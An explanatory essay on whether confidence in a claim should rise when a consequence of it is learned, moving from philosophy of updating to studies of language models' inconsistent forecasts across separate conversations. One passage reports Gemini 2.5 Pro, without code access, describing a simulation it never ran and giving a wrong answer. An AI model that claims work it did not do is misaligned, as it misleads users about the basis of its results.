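The blogger nostalgebraist thinks that probabilities don't describe, even approximately, what someone who misses implications believes. Their essay, listed on the LessWrong forum's *Bayes theorem* page under September 2018, uses the statements "California will be a US state in 2100" and "the US will exist in 2100". Everyone knows that the first implies the second, but nobody keeps a table of every possible statement and how it relates to the others. People come up with a feeling of confidence when asked, and both statements may just feel "very likely". nostalgebraist argues that if people turn these feelings into numbers, say 98% for each, they will keep finding new violations of the laws of probability, however many they repair.

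One reply is that a person's beliefs are the odds at which they would bet at a given moment, however messy, and that noticing an implication is one more thing to update on. Suppose someone gives 98% to both "California is a state" and "the US exists", and treats the two as independent. When they notice that the first implies the second, they rule out the possibility that California is a state but the US does not exist. Their confidence that California is a state then falls to 97.96%, and their confidence that the US exists rises to 99.96%. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because California can't be a state unless the US exists.

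nostalgebraist answers that the method goes wrong with longer chains. Take "Anna is in Montmartre", "in Paris", "in the Île-de-France", "in France" and "in Europe", and give each a credence of 0.7, independently of the others. Crossing out every impossible combination raises "Anna is in Europe" to 0.99. With a chain of ten statements, the last would reach 0.9999, although nobody has learned anything about Anna. A defender can say that a person should be suspicious of whoever chose the intermediate statements. But the same thing could happen by bad luck, without anyone choosing them.

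The problem is the starting credences. Nobody who considers the combination "in Paris but not in France" gives it a serious probability, so nobody actually holds the independent credences. The father's table is more realistic, because a person can think about a Friday the 13th in a month that begins on a Monday and not notice that it is impossible. Tables like his are therefore a fair model of implications that take some work to see. For obvious implications, nostalgebraist makes a good case that the numbers are partly an artefact of the question. The numbers can still be useful for a single decision, such as whether to insure against something.

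### When someone says it

Twenty students have taken an exam. Anna, who has not seen the results, gives a probability of 0.30 to "all of them passed", 0.50 to "some but not all passed" and 0.20 to "none passed". The claim that all passed implies that some did. If she learned only that at least one student had passed, her credence in the claim would rise to 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375.

But suppose the teacher tells her, "Some of them passed." A teacher who knew that everyone had passed would probably have said so. Say the chance that the teacher uses the word "some" is 0.1 if all passed, 0.9 if only some did and zero if none did. Then

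P(all passed | the teacher said "some") = (0.30 × 0.1) / (0.30 × 0.1 + 0.50 × 0.9) = 0.03 / 0.48 ≈ 0.06

Anna's confidence falls from 0.30 to 0.06 after she hears a true consequence of the claim. She learned that the teacher *said* "some", which the claim does not imply, so the fall does not break the updating rule. For the same reason, a friend's remark that Anna is "somewhere in France" can count against her being in Paris.

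The philosopher Paul Grice used the term "implicature" for something a speaker suggests without literally stating it. When a teacher says "Some of them passed", the words do not literally mean "not all", since the teacher could add "in fact, all of them did" without contradiction. Listeners infer "not all" because they assume that the teacher knows the results and would have said "all" if everyone had passed.

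The inference fails if either assumption fails. For example, a teacher who has marked only half the papers may say "some" because the other results aren't known yet. With Anna's other numbers unchanged, her credence falls only if the chance of hearing "some" when all passed is below about 0.64. Above that, it rises, reaching 0.375 if the teacher is equally likely to say "some" in both cases. In general, a report lowers confidence in a claim if the report was less likely given the claim than it was overall. Experimenters who add a consequence to a language model's prompt also have to allow for this, because the added sentence may look like something a person chose to write.

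### Choosing which facts to show

How someone learns a fact can affect what it is evidence for, even when nobody states the fact. In the Monty Hall problem, there is a car behind one of three doors and a goat behind each of the others, and a contestant picks door 1. The claim that the car is behind door 1 implies that there is a goat behind door 3. If the wind blows door 3 open and reveals a goat, the contestant's credence that the car is behind door 1 rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

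In the game, the host knows where the car is and always opens a door that the contestant did not pick and that has a goat behind it. If the car is behind door 2, the host has to open door 3. If it is behind door 1, the host can open either of the others. Call the chance that the host then chooses door 3 q. After the host opens door 3, the credence in door 1 is

(1/3 × q) / (1/3 × q + 1/3 × 1) = q / (1 + q)

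If the host chooses at random, q is 1/2 and the credence stays at 1/3. This is the usual version of the puzzle, in which the contestant should switch to door 2. But suppose door 2 is nearer and the host opens it nine times out of ten when there is a choice. Then q is 0.1, and seeing a goat behind door 3 lowers the credence in door 1 to 0.09. The contestant sees a goat behind door 3 in every case, but the right credence is 0.50, 0.33 or 0.09 depending on how the door came to be open.

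Selective reporting has the same effect outside game shows. The claim that a drug succeeded in all five of its trials implies that it succeeded in the Lyon trial. If the manufacturer announces only the Lyon success, readers should become less confident in the claim, because a company with five successes would normally announce all of them.

### When a consequence becomes less credible

Confidence can also fall because someone comes to doubt the consequence. One of Anna's colleagues has a credence of 0.8 that Anna is in France and 0.4 that she is in Paris, mainly because of a postcard with what looks like a French stamp. On a second look, the colleague is less sure about the stamp, and her credence that Anna is in France drops to 0.6. Standard conditionalization doesn't determine her new credence that Anna is in Paris, because she hasn't become certain of anything. It also can never lower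 a credence of 1.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. It averages the credence the person would have in the claim if the consequence were true and the credence they would have if it were false, using the *new* credences in the consequence as weights:

P_new(H) = P_old(H | E) × P_new(E) + P_old(H | not E) × P_new(not E)

The colleague's credence that Anna is in Paris was 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 given that Anna is in France, and zero given that she is not. Her new credence in Paris is therefore 0.5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.4 = 0.3, so her credences in France and Paris have both fallen by a quarter. Whenever H implies E, the second term is zero, and credence in H rises or falls in the same proportion as credence in E.

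In Jeffrey's example, an observer looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight. Before looking closely, the observer gives credence 0.30 to the cloth being green, 0.30 to blue and 0.40 to violet. Afterwards the credences are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. If the observer had initially given 0.20 to "this is Anna's violet scarf", that credence would fall to 0.025. Jeffrey doubted that any sentence could capture exactly what the observer saw, so his rule takes the new credences as its input.

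The rule assumes that the news affects the claim only through the consequence. Suppose the colleague can make out the letters "ARI" in the postmark, which could be from Paris or from Bari, in Italy. Her credence that Anna is in France might still drop to 0.6, but if Anna is in France, she is now almost certainly in Paris. If the colleague's credence in Paris given France is 0.95, her credence in Paris would rise from 0.4 to 0.57.

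### How the consequence came to be true

Learning something that a claim implies can also reduce confidence in the claim. If Anna is in Paris, she is in France. But a photo of her on a French beach makes it certain that she is in France and very unlikely that she is in Paris. The usual explanation is that the photo shows more than the fact that she is in France, and that a person should update on everything they learn. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, argues that this explanation is too easy. People often learn that something is true together with hints about *how* it is true, and Yablo thinks a rule for updating should take those hints into account directly.

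Al and Betty each toss a fair coin. The claim that both coins land heads has a probability of 1/4, and it implies that at least one lands heads, which has a probability of 3/4. If an observer learns from a sign only that at least one coin landed heads, their credence in two heads should rise to 1/3, by conditionalization. Suppose instead that the observer sees one coin land heads, without knowing whose it is, while the other is hidden behind a curtain. The hidden coin still has a 1/2 chance of being heads, so the observer's credence in two heads should be 1/2.

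Yablo also lists cases in which the observer is certain of at least one head, but their credence in two heads has *fallen*, to 1/5 or to zero. A glimpse of the other coin would lower it to 1/5 if that coin looked 80% likely to be tails, and to zero if it was clearly tails.

Martin Gardner ran into the same issue with a puzzle that asks how likely it is that a family's two children are both boys, given that at least one is. He first treated 1/2 as a wrong answer, but later decided that the puzzle leaves out how one learned about the boy.

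Yablo's replacement for conditionalization, "active conditioning", resembles Jeffrey's rule. The person lists the facts that the observation might have revealed. For each fact, they take their old credence in the claim given that the observation revealed that fact. They then average these credences, weighting each by their new credence that the observation revealed the corresponding fact. For example, a patient has a credence of 0.5 that their ankle is broken and treats breaks as independent of sprains. A doctor says that the ankle is "sprained, or sprained and broken". This is logically equivalent to "sprained", so conditionalizing on it leaves the credence at 0.5. If the patient thinks the doctor is equally likely to have established only that the ankle is sprained or that it is both sprained and broken, active conditioning gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75.

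A defender of conditionalization can get the same answer by treating the doctor's choice of words as evidence, as with the teacher's "some". A doctor who had found only a sprain would hardly have mentioned a break. Likewise, the person who glimpsed a coin that looked like tails learned about the glimpse, not just that there was at least one head. Yablo grants that there is "nothing definitively wrong" with describing the evidence this way. The objection is that a full description of a glimpse or a tone of voice would be enormously complicated, and nobody has prior credences about it. A Bayesian can always invent suitable priors afterwards, but that doesn't help someone trying to decide what to believe.

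This is a problem for conditionalization as practical advice, but it doesn't undermine the proof of the updating rule. Yablo disputes that "she learned E" describes what happened fully enough to determine her new credence. Both sides agree that someone can find out that at least one coin landed heads and, depending on what she saw, reasonably lower her credence in two heads from 0.25 to 0.20.

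## Do a model's separate answers respect implication?

A researcher can test the ordering rule by asking a language model about a claim in one conversation and about its consequence in another. Filbry and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, how likely Russia was to control at least 75% of Donbass, a region in eastern Ukraine, at the end of October 2026. The model answered 80%. When asked in a separate conversation about at least 70% of Donbass, it answered 60%. If Russia controls at least 75% of the region, it also controls at least 70%, so the second answer should have been at least as high as the first.

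Researchers like to run such tests on forecasts because they can spot a mistake like this one without waiting until the end of October. In 2023 Lukas Fluri and colleagues proposed checking whether a model's answers are consistent with each other in cases where nobody can yet check whether they are right. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 failed even simple checks, such as whether the probabilities they gave for an event and its opposite add up to 1.

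### Putting a price on a contradiction

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, expanded the idea to ten checks, including the ordering rule. They collected questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and from news articles. GPT-4o then wrote related questions, such as a consequence of the original, and a second call to a language model removed pairs that lacked the intended relation. The researchers asked the tested model each question separately.

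A forecaster who gives 0.51 to a claim and 0.50 to its consequence has broken the rule, but the violation hardly matters. Paleka and colleagues measure how bad a violation is by treating the forecasts as prices in a betting market where trades move the prices. A trader who moves the price of a statement from p to r earns ln(r/p) if the statement turns out true and ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) if it turns out false, where ln is the natural logarithm and a negative number is a loss. The size of the violation is the largest profit the trader can guarantee.

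Take Anna's brother when he gave 0.5 to "Anna is in Paris" and 0.4 to "Anna is in France". Suppose a trader moves both prices to just under 0.45. If Anna is in Paris, the trader loses a little on the first statement, gains slightly more on the second, and ends up about 0.01 ahead. If she is abroad, the profit is again about 0.01. If she is elsewhere in France, the trader gains on both statements and makes about 0.21. So the guaranteed profit is 0.01, and no other trade guarantees more. For a claim priced at a and a consequence with a lower price b, the guaranteed profit is

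−2 ln(√(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b)))

Paleka and colleagues derive this formula for two wordings of the same question. It also applies when a claim is priced above another claim it implies, because the trader's best move is again to bring both prices to the same value.

They count a pair as inconsistent if the guaranteed profit is at least 0.01, so the brother's pair only just qualifies. Gemini's answers about Donbass would give 0.049. For the same gap, the formula gives a larger profit when the probabilities are near 0 or 1. If the brother had given 0.11 to Paris and 0.01 to France, the gap would still be ten percentage points, but the guaranteed profit would be 0.057. This makes sense, since someone who gives Paris 11% and France 1% is wrong by a factor of at least eleven about one of them or badly wrong about both.

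By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, broke the ordering rule in 27% of the pairs based on forecasting sites and 18% of those based on news articles. It did much worse on checks that require an exact sum or match. It failed 58% (forecasting sites) and 52% (news articles) of the pairs of an event and its opposite, and 56% and 53% of the pairs of differently worded questions about the same event.

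Part of the difference is that the ordering rule is easier to satisfy. If a model gives 0.3 to a claim and 0.6 to its consequence, either number can be off by quite a lot without reversing the order. Two wordings of the same question imply each other, so the ordering rule applies in both directions and their credences must be equal. Any difference larger than the 0.01 threshold then counts as a violation.

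If consistent models were also accurate, researchers could use consistency to judge forecasts years before the events. The evidence for this link is weak for the ordering rule. Across the models tested, the size of ordering violations correlated with forecasting error at 0.51 on questions from forecasting sites and only 0.21 on questions from news articles. Violations on a check of conditional probabilities correlated much more strongly with error, at 0.92 and 0.71. Paleka and colleagues also adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to remove violations of particular rules, but this did not reliably improve its accuracy or its performance on the other checks.

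### Separate conversations and shared ones

The Donbass question was part of a larger test. Filbry and colleagues built ten series of questions, each with six thresholds that become harder to meet. In the Donbass series, the thresholds rose from at least 70% to at least 95% in steps of five percentage points. They also wrote ten pairs of questions about an event and its opposite, and ten pairs that described the same event in different words. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's smaller Gemma 4 31B and an older open model, Qwen 2.5 32B.

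When each question had its own conversation, almost every combination of model and rule showed violations in more than half of the scenarios. The researchers then asked the related questions one after another in a single conversation, so that the model could see its earlier answers. Gemini then failed only 3 of the 30 scenarios, Gemma failed 1, and Qwen also improved a great deal.

So the models can mostly apply these rules when they have the relevant numbers in front of them. But people usually ask about one thing at a time, so the models often won't have those numbers. If one user asks about 70% of Donbass and another about 75%, neither will see a contradiction between the answers. The order of the questions also made the single-conversation test easier. The thresholds in each series became steadily harder, so a model could pass by never giving a higher number than its last one.

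The results for separate conversations may look a little worse than they should. A series counted as a failure if any of its six answers was higher than the answer to an easier threshold, even by one percentage point. Filbry and colleagues chose this rule because a bookmaker can turn any gap into a large profit by raising the stakes. If a model's six answers came in a random order with no ties, only one series in 720 would pass. But the answers were sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which adds some randomness, and some thresholds were close together. In one series, the thresholds for an index of US house prices included 340, 345, 350 and 355. A fairly sensible forecaster with slightly noisy answers could therefore fail often.

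Chance is a less convincing explanation for the larger reversals. Gemma made the same mistake about Donbass as Gemini, giving 70% for the easier threshold and 80% for the harder one. Qwen gave a 30% chance that Nvidia's share price would close below $140 at some point in 2026, but a 60% chance that it would close below $130.

Prophet Arena, another forecasting test, scores more leniently. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) look for chains of outcomes in which each implies the next. For example, a Bitcoin price above $220,000 implies a price above $200,000. Their "logical chain score" is the share of neighbouring pairs in a chain that the model puts in the right order, with ties allowed. Six thresholds form five neighbouring pairs, so one reversed pair would lower the score to 0.8, while Filbry and colleagues would count the whole series as a failure.

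Yang and colleagues conclude that most models already handle nested outcomes reliably. However, their models received recent news and current market prices before forecasting all the outcomes of an event. Traders have good reason to keep those prices in order, because they can profit from any reversal. A model that stayed close to the prices would do well on the chain score without working out any implications. The result therefore doesn't conflict with the high failure rates in separate conversations, where the models had no such help.

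### Permitted answers that count as errors

The ordering rule allows a claim and its consequence to have the same credence, but some tests require the consequence to have a higher one. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, used GPT-4o to write several hundred uncertain claims, along with a more specific and a more general version of each, and checked them by hand. Seven models, the strongest being GPT-4o, then gave a probability for each statement. On average, they rated the specific version below the original in only 58% of cases and the general version above it in 72%.

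Freedman and Toni counted ties as errors, so some of the pairs marked wrong may not be violations. If they all were, these figures would be terrible, since random numbers would get about half of the pairs right. Freedman and Toni argue that ties are wrong because the two claims in each pair differ by a possibility that has some chance of being true. For example, one claim is that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people, and the more general version also allows the averages to be equal. That added possibility is perhaps very unlikely, so a model that answers in round percentages could sensibly give both claims 20%.

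One of their results suggests that ties account for some of the errors. Besides asking GPT-4o for a percentage, they looked up its five most likely answers and averaged them, weighted by probability. If its likely answers were 95 and 90, the average might be 94, so exact ties should be rarer. Averaging this way raised GPT-4o's score from 66% to 76% for the specific versions and from 74% to 83% for the general ones. They tested GPT-4o on only 100 pairs of each kind, so these figures are rough. Still, if few ties were left, GPT-4o put about a fifth of the pairs in the wrong order.

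A test can also be unfair because its questions aren't related in the way it assumes. Filbry and colleagues treated "Will federal courts block the restrictions on mail-in ballots?" and "Will federal courts strike down the restrictions?" as two wordings of one question. But a court can block a rule for a few months while it hears a case, then let the rule stand. Striking down therefore implies blocking, but not the reverse. Qwen gave 70% to blocking and 60% to striking down, which counted as a violation even though it is reasonable. Gemini gave 30% to blocking and 35% to striking down, and Gemma gave 60% and 70%. Those answers are wrong whether or not the two questions are equivalent, because striking down can't be more likely than blocking.

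### Two-step questions

Matta and colleagues looked for ordering violations in factual questions, using 1,500 two-step questions from the MuSiQue dataset. Such a question might be "In which country is the city where Anna is staying?" If the city is Lille, the second step is "In which country is Lille?" The researchers reasoned that the second question is strictly easier because the first step is already done. So a model should be at least as confident in its answer to the second step as in its answer to the full question.

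They sampled 16 replies to each question from a Qwen reasoning model and took the share of the most common answer as its confidence. By this measure, the model was less confident about the second step in 31.0% of cases. When they asked the same model to state its confidence as a number, this happened in only 4.9% of cases.

The stated numbers were so close to certainty that they mostly passed by default, which is why the lower figure does not show that they are more coherent. In another test, the researchers added up the model's stated confidence in each of the different answers it had given to the same question. Only one answer could be right, so the total should have been 1. On average it was off by about 5, which means the model was nearly certain of roughly six mutually exclusive answers.

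The figure of 31.0% is also hard to interpret, because the answer to the full question doesn't strictly entail the answer to the second step. Suppose Anna's neighbour has a credence of 0.9 that Anna is in Paris and 0.1 that she is in Lille. The neighbour isn't sure which side of the Belgian border Lille is on, and gives 0.6 to France. Her credence that Anna is in France is then

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96

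Anna is in fact in Lille. If someone asks the neighbour which country Lille is in, she will say "France" with a confidence of 0.6, well below the 0.96 she gave the same answer to the full question. She is still coherent, because "Anna is in France" does not entail "Lille is in France", since Anna might be in Paris. The claim that does entail it is "Anna is in Lille, and Lille is in France", to which she gives only 0.06. Matta and colleagues would nevertheless count her lower confidence in the 0.6 answer as a violation.

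Matta and colleagues define a correct answer to the full question as getting both steps right, and under that definition the entailment holds. But their measure of confidence uses only the final answer, which a model can reach by a different first step. Their test is therefore strict only for a model that already knows the linking fact, here that Anna is in Lille. (An appendix describes the pairs differently, as the full question and its *first* step. That would not help, because someone can be sure that Anna is in France without knowing which city she is in.)

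Sampling noise may add to the count. Suppose a model would give its favourite answer 90% of the time to both questions. With 16 replies to each, the second step would score lower by chance in about 38% of cases. If every shortfall counts, a model with no real difference in confidence could do worse than the one Matta and colleagues tested. They say that many of the falls were substantial, which noise would not explain so easily. They also point out that taking more samples made a different problem, sensitivity to rewording, look worse, but that doesn't show how noise affects the ordering test.

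In smaller tests of five other models, violation rates ranged from 14% (Llama 3.2 3B) to 40% (Llama 3 8B). The standard errors imply that each rate is based on only 14 to 40 questions, too few to establish which model is more coherent. The two-step questions show that a model's confidence often drops when someone supplies the first step, but they don't show how often that drop is irrational.

### Checking all the rules at once

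A model can be incoherent without breaking the ordering rule. In one case from Andrews and Sarkar, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, forecast how a share price would move the next day. It gave a probability of 0.40 to a small fall, 0.38 to a small rise or no change, and 0.82 to either of these. Each of the first two outcomes implies the third, which has the highest probability, so the forecasts follow the rule. But the first two outcomes can't both happen, so the third probability should be the sum of theirs, which is 0.78.

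To catch violations of every kind, Andrews and Sarkar search for the most profitable set of bets against all of a model's forecasts together. Call the model's probability for event i p_i, and the bookmaker's stake on that event b_i, which is negative for a bet against it. For each possible outcome j, M_ij is 1 if event i happens in that outcome and 0 if it doesn't. The guaranteed profit is

max over b of [ min over j of Σ b_i (M_ij − p_i) ], with Σ |b_i| ≤ 1

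The sum inside the brackets is what the bookmaker wins in outcome j. The minimum picks out the worst outcome, and the maximum is over all ways of spreading one dollar across the bets. This is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly and exactly. In the share price example, the bookmaker does best by putting a third of a dollar on the small fall, a third on the small rise, and a third against the combination. This wins about 1.1 cents whatever the price does.

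The researchers divided the possible price changes into four ranges and asked about all 14 events that combine one, two or three of them. In 36 pairs of these events, one implies the other. They asked each question in a separate session and repeated the exercise for 100 combinations of a stock and a date. They tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, all from 2026.

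GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent model: betting against its forecasts guaranteed an average profit of 0.2 cents per dollar staked. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, at 20 cents. None of the newer, more capable models from Anthropic and OpenAI was more coherent than GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from the previous year, though they ran at their default settings, which may involve different amounts of reasoning. Models with more coherent forecasts also tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91).

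The profit also limits how badly a model can have broken the ordering rule. If a claim has a higher probability than its consequence, the bookmaker can guarantee at least half the gap per dollar, as with the brother's 5 cents on a gap of ten percentage points. For GPT-OSS-120B, the largest reversal among the 36 pairs can therefore have averaged no more than 0.4 percentage points. For Mistral Small 3.2 the limit is 40 points, so the profit doesn't show how much of its incoherence came from reversals and how much from probabilities that didn't add up correctly.

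The forecasts of GPT-OSS-120B became much less coherent when the prompt contained irrelevant remarks. In one version, the user said they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. In others, they said they were feeling optimistic, or that their phone battery was at 70%. Most such remarks increased the guaranteed profit, in the worst cases about tenfold. Naming the company also increased it, and adding a news headline increased it further. Real users' questions are full of such details, so the 0.2 cents from a bare list of numbers probably understates how incoherent the model's forecasts are in ordinary use.

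As in the test by Filbry and colleagues, the problem nearly disappeared when the model could see the related questions together. Asking GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in one prompt reduced the guaranteed profit to about what rounding alone would produce. Randomness was not the main cause of the problem, since the model gave the same answer in all five repetitions for 95% of the questions.

Contradictions between separate answers persist in more recent models. Potash's comparison of direct and calculated probabilities found them in tests that included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. However, those tests measured whether several probabilities combine correctly, not specifically whether they follow the ordering that implication requires.

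### Yes-or-no answers

Closure tests use yes-or-no answers instead of probabilities. *Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models* introduces a set of 3,200 such tests, called ECF-Bench. In each test, a model answers questions about several premises and a conclusion in separate queries. It fails if it says yes to all the premises but no to a conclusion that follows from them. The theorem prover Z3 confirmed that the conclusions follow, so the tests avoid the doubts about the two-step questions. Seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023, failed between 17% and 58% of the time, depending on the type of logic and the number of steps.

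But as in the preface paradox, a model can accept several premises and reject the conclusion they imply without being incoherent, because small doubts about the premises can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. These failures of closure would be much stronger evidence of incoherence if the model had been almost certain of each premise, but yes-or-no answers don't show how certain it was.

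GPT-4's overall failure rate fell from 18.7% to 9.1% with two simple remedies: asking repeatedly and comparing the answers, and repeating the earlier premises in the prompt before asking about the conclusion. The second remedy changes what the test measures, because the model no longer has to keep separate answers consistent and only has to draw a conclusion from premises in the prompt. It still failed about one time in eleven, which suggests that some of GPT-4's errors were mistakes in reasoning.

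Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested something closer to rewording. Their benchmark, CRTBench, has 350 families of five questions. In one family, the original question gives the rule that the ground is wet if it is raining, adds that it is raining, and asks about the ground. Another version replaces the rule with its contrapositive, "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining." Others add a double negation, turn the question into its opposite, or use the passive voice. All the versions except the opposite should have the same answer.

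GPT-5.4-mini got 98.9% of the original questions right, but it got all five versions right in only 60.3% of families. The comparison is a little unfair because the second figure requires five correct answers instead of one. A model that got each version right 90% of the time, independently, would get all five right only 59% of the time. The measure also mixes consistency with accuracy, since a model that gave the same wrong answer to every version would count as inconsistent.

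GPT-5.4-mini did worse when rewording changed a sentence's logical form. It answered both the original and the new version correctly in 98.7% of cases when the only change was to the passive voice, but in 84.6% with a double negation and 72.4% with the contrapositive. Someone who fails to see that two sentences are equivalent has missed an implication, as Anna's father had before he counted the days of the month, although these implications take only a second or two to work out.

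### What reasoning changes

Letting a model reason before it answers has very different effects in these tests. In the table, higher percentages are better. Freedman and Toni added the instruction "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, while Gu and Chen used the models' built-in reasoning at a high setting.

| Test | What it checks | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedman and Toni, specific versions, average of seven models | Ordering, with ties as errors | 58.4% | 57.6% |
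| Freedman and Toni, general versions, average of seven models | Ordering, with ties as errors | 71.8% | 72.9% |
| Gu and Chen, GPT-5.4-mini | Rewording, all five versions right | 60.3% | 85.4% |
| Gu and Chen, GPT-5.4 | Rewording, all five versions right | 86.6% | 86.6% |

Telling models to think step by step made almost no difference in the ordering test. Those models were old and the instruction is a weak form of reasoning, but the newer Gemma 4 also gave contradictory answers about Donbass in separate conversations with its reasoning mode on. Even careful reasoning about 75% of the region doesn't give a model access to its answer about 70% in another conversation. The model could still consider related thresholds before answering, and Andrews and Sarkar suggest training models to do this.

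Reasoning step by step reduced closure failures on ECF-Bench but did not eliminate them. On rewording, GPT-5.4-mini's built-in reasoning raised its score by 25 percentage points, compared with only 1.4 for telling it to think step by step.

Reasoning left GPT-5.4's total score unchanged, but its score on questions with nested negations rose from 50% to 94%. Its score on questions with words such as "all" and "some" fell from 92% to 20%, because the model kept answering "Cannot be determined". Gu and Chen count all 119 of these answers as wrong. That may be too strict if any of the questions ask whether an "all" claim implies a "some" claim. In modern logic, "All unicorns are white" is true if there are no unicorns, so it doesn't imply that some unicorns are white. A model that thinks harder about such a question might therefore have a good reason to answer "Cannot be determined", although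 most people would say yes.

Reasoning helps most when a single prompt contains everything the model needs. Filbry and colleagues tested this by having models update probabilities from evidence. They invented families of proteins and gave each model the starting probabilities, some measurement results and the exact chance of each result for each protein. In one example, four proteins were equally likely at first. After one measurement, the correct probability was 0.967 for a protein called Xylocorein and 0.033 for one called Nebulase. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 gave 0.643 and 0.357, so it correctly rated Xylocorein as more likely but was far too uncertain. With reasoning, it calculated both probabilities exactly.

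They also had the models play Twenty Questions, identifying an animal from yes-or-no answers. Without reasoning, the five models tested ended up giving the right animal or protein a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal reasoner would. With reasoning, Gemma 4's probabilities in Twenty Questions mostly stayed consistent with its own judgements about individual answers for up to ten questions.

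A harder version of the protein task had no exact formula and required a computer simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this requirement, but in one example, with no way to run code, it described running a simulation anyway and gave a probability of 0.85 to a protein whose correct probability was 0.26. With access to Python, it wrote and ran the simulation and answered 0.27.

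## Does confidence rise when a consequence is added to the prompt?

To test the updating rule, a researcher can ask a model how likely it is that Anna is in Paris, then ask again with a sentence added to the prompt. The correct answer depends on how the added sentence relates to the claim. "Anna is in France" is a consequence of the claim, so adding it must not lower the model's confidence. "Anna is in Montmartre", a district of Paris, is a premise that implies the claim, so adding it should bring the model's confidence close to 100%. "Anna packed a French phrasebook" is loose support, which usually makes Paris more likely, although the laws of probability don't require that.

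Only the first kind of sentence tests the updating rule directly, and no published study seems to measure a model's confidence in a claim, add a strict consequence to the prompt as a known fact, and then measure confidence again. Nearly all the experiments instead add premises or statements that loosely support the claim. In those experiments, confidence usually rises when it should, but in a minority of cases it falls, for reasons that are hard to interpret.

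### Facts that follow from the claim

In the nearest thing to a direct test, *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to compare pairs of arguments about an unnamed "property P". One argument might say that sparrows and eagles have the property, so all birds have it. The other would add that hawks have it too. The claim that all birds have the property logically implies each of these facts, so the longer list should make the claim at least as probable as the shorter one.

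GPT-4 preferred the longer list for all three subjects tested (mammals, birds and vehicles). The statistical result was strong enough to imply that it did so in at least 20 of the 24 pairs for each subject. GPT-3.5 clearly preferred the longer list for mammals and vehicles, but not for birds. GPT-4 also tended to find a varied list, such as a hippo and a hamster, more convincing than a uniform one, such as a hippo and a rhino. This is correct if the varied facts were less likely to be true together, since a surprising consequence raises confidence in a claim more. The human participants showed no preference for varied lists.

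However, GPT-4 may have been following a cruder rule, that more facts make a stronger argument. Han and colleagues found this idea in its written reasoning. When the claim was about one kind of bird, GPT-4 judged that facts about another bird and an insect supported it better than the fact about the other bird alone. People tend to think the opposite, because the insect suggests that the property has nothing to do with being a bird. The crude rule gives the right answer whenever the extra fact is a consequence of the claim, so a model could pass this test without detecting any implication. But GPT-4 didn't always apply the rule, since it usually preferred the argument without the insect when the claim was about all birds.

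Han and colleagues also never asked how likely the claims were when no facts were given, a question that is hard to answer sensibly when the property is unnamed.

In the game Twenty Questions, a model's confidence can be measured before any consequence is added. If the hidden animal is a zebra, the correct answer to "Does it have four legs?" is yes. Each correct answer follows from the claim that the animal is a zebra, together with ordinary facts about zebras, so a model that knows those facts should never become less confident in "zebra" as the answers come in. *Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents* tracked the probability that Qwen3 models assigned to the true answer during such games and found that they struggled to update. Filbry and colleagues likewise found that models update inaccurately when they do not reason first. But the updating rule only forbids a fall in probability,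 so a probability that rises too slowly does not break it.

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a true consequence as proof. This is called affirming the consequent, as in "If Anna is in Paris, she is in France. She is in France, so she is in Paris." *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025) gave models arguments of this and other forms and asked whether the conclusion followed. Most models did worst on this form among the invalid arguments, and among the valid ones they mostly did worst on the form "Anna is not in France, so she is not in Paris." The questions were about whether the conclusion follows, not how likely it is, so a wrong "yes" shows that the model misunderstood the argument but not how its confidence changed.

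### Passages that support an answer

Kim and colleagues compared models' confidence with and without a passage of evidence. The table shows the average confidence that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o stated on science questions. Both are 2024 versions, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

| What the prompt contained besides the question | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.851 | 0.925 |
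| A passage supporting the right answer | 0.943 | 0.986 |
| About half of that passage | 0.928 | 0.948 |
| The passage, plus sentences contradicting half of it | 0.945 | 0.977 |
| A lucky guess or vague memory that gave the right answer | 0.835 | 0.902 |
| A version in which every sentence conflicted with the original | 0.827 | 0.875 |
| A passage about a different question | 0.714 | 0.861 |

Good evidence raised confidence whether Kim and colleagues measured it by asking for a number, using token probabilities or sampling repeatedly. In their maths problems, the evidence was a worked solution, which is a premise that implies the answer, so confidence should be close to 1. It was 0.998 for GPT-3.5 and 0.991 for GPT-4o.

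In the last row, a passage about something else lowered GPT-3.5's confidence more than a passage full of false statements did, though it should have made no difference. The drop was partly justified, because GPT-3.5's accuracy also fell, from 67% to 53%. The passage seems to have distracted the model. So if a model's confidence falls after a researcher adds a true consequence, the cause could simply be the extra sentence in the prompt.

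The averages also mix different claims, because each figure is the model's confidence in whatever answer it gave, and that answer could change when the passage was added. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the science questions rose from 67% to 84% with good evidence, so it must have changed its answer to at least 17% of them. On the maths problems, adding a solution with every step altered raised its average confidence from 0.74 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. It had presumably become confident in the wrong answers that the altered solutions led to. A test of the updating rule has to measure confidence in the same claim before and after the passage is added.

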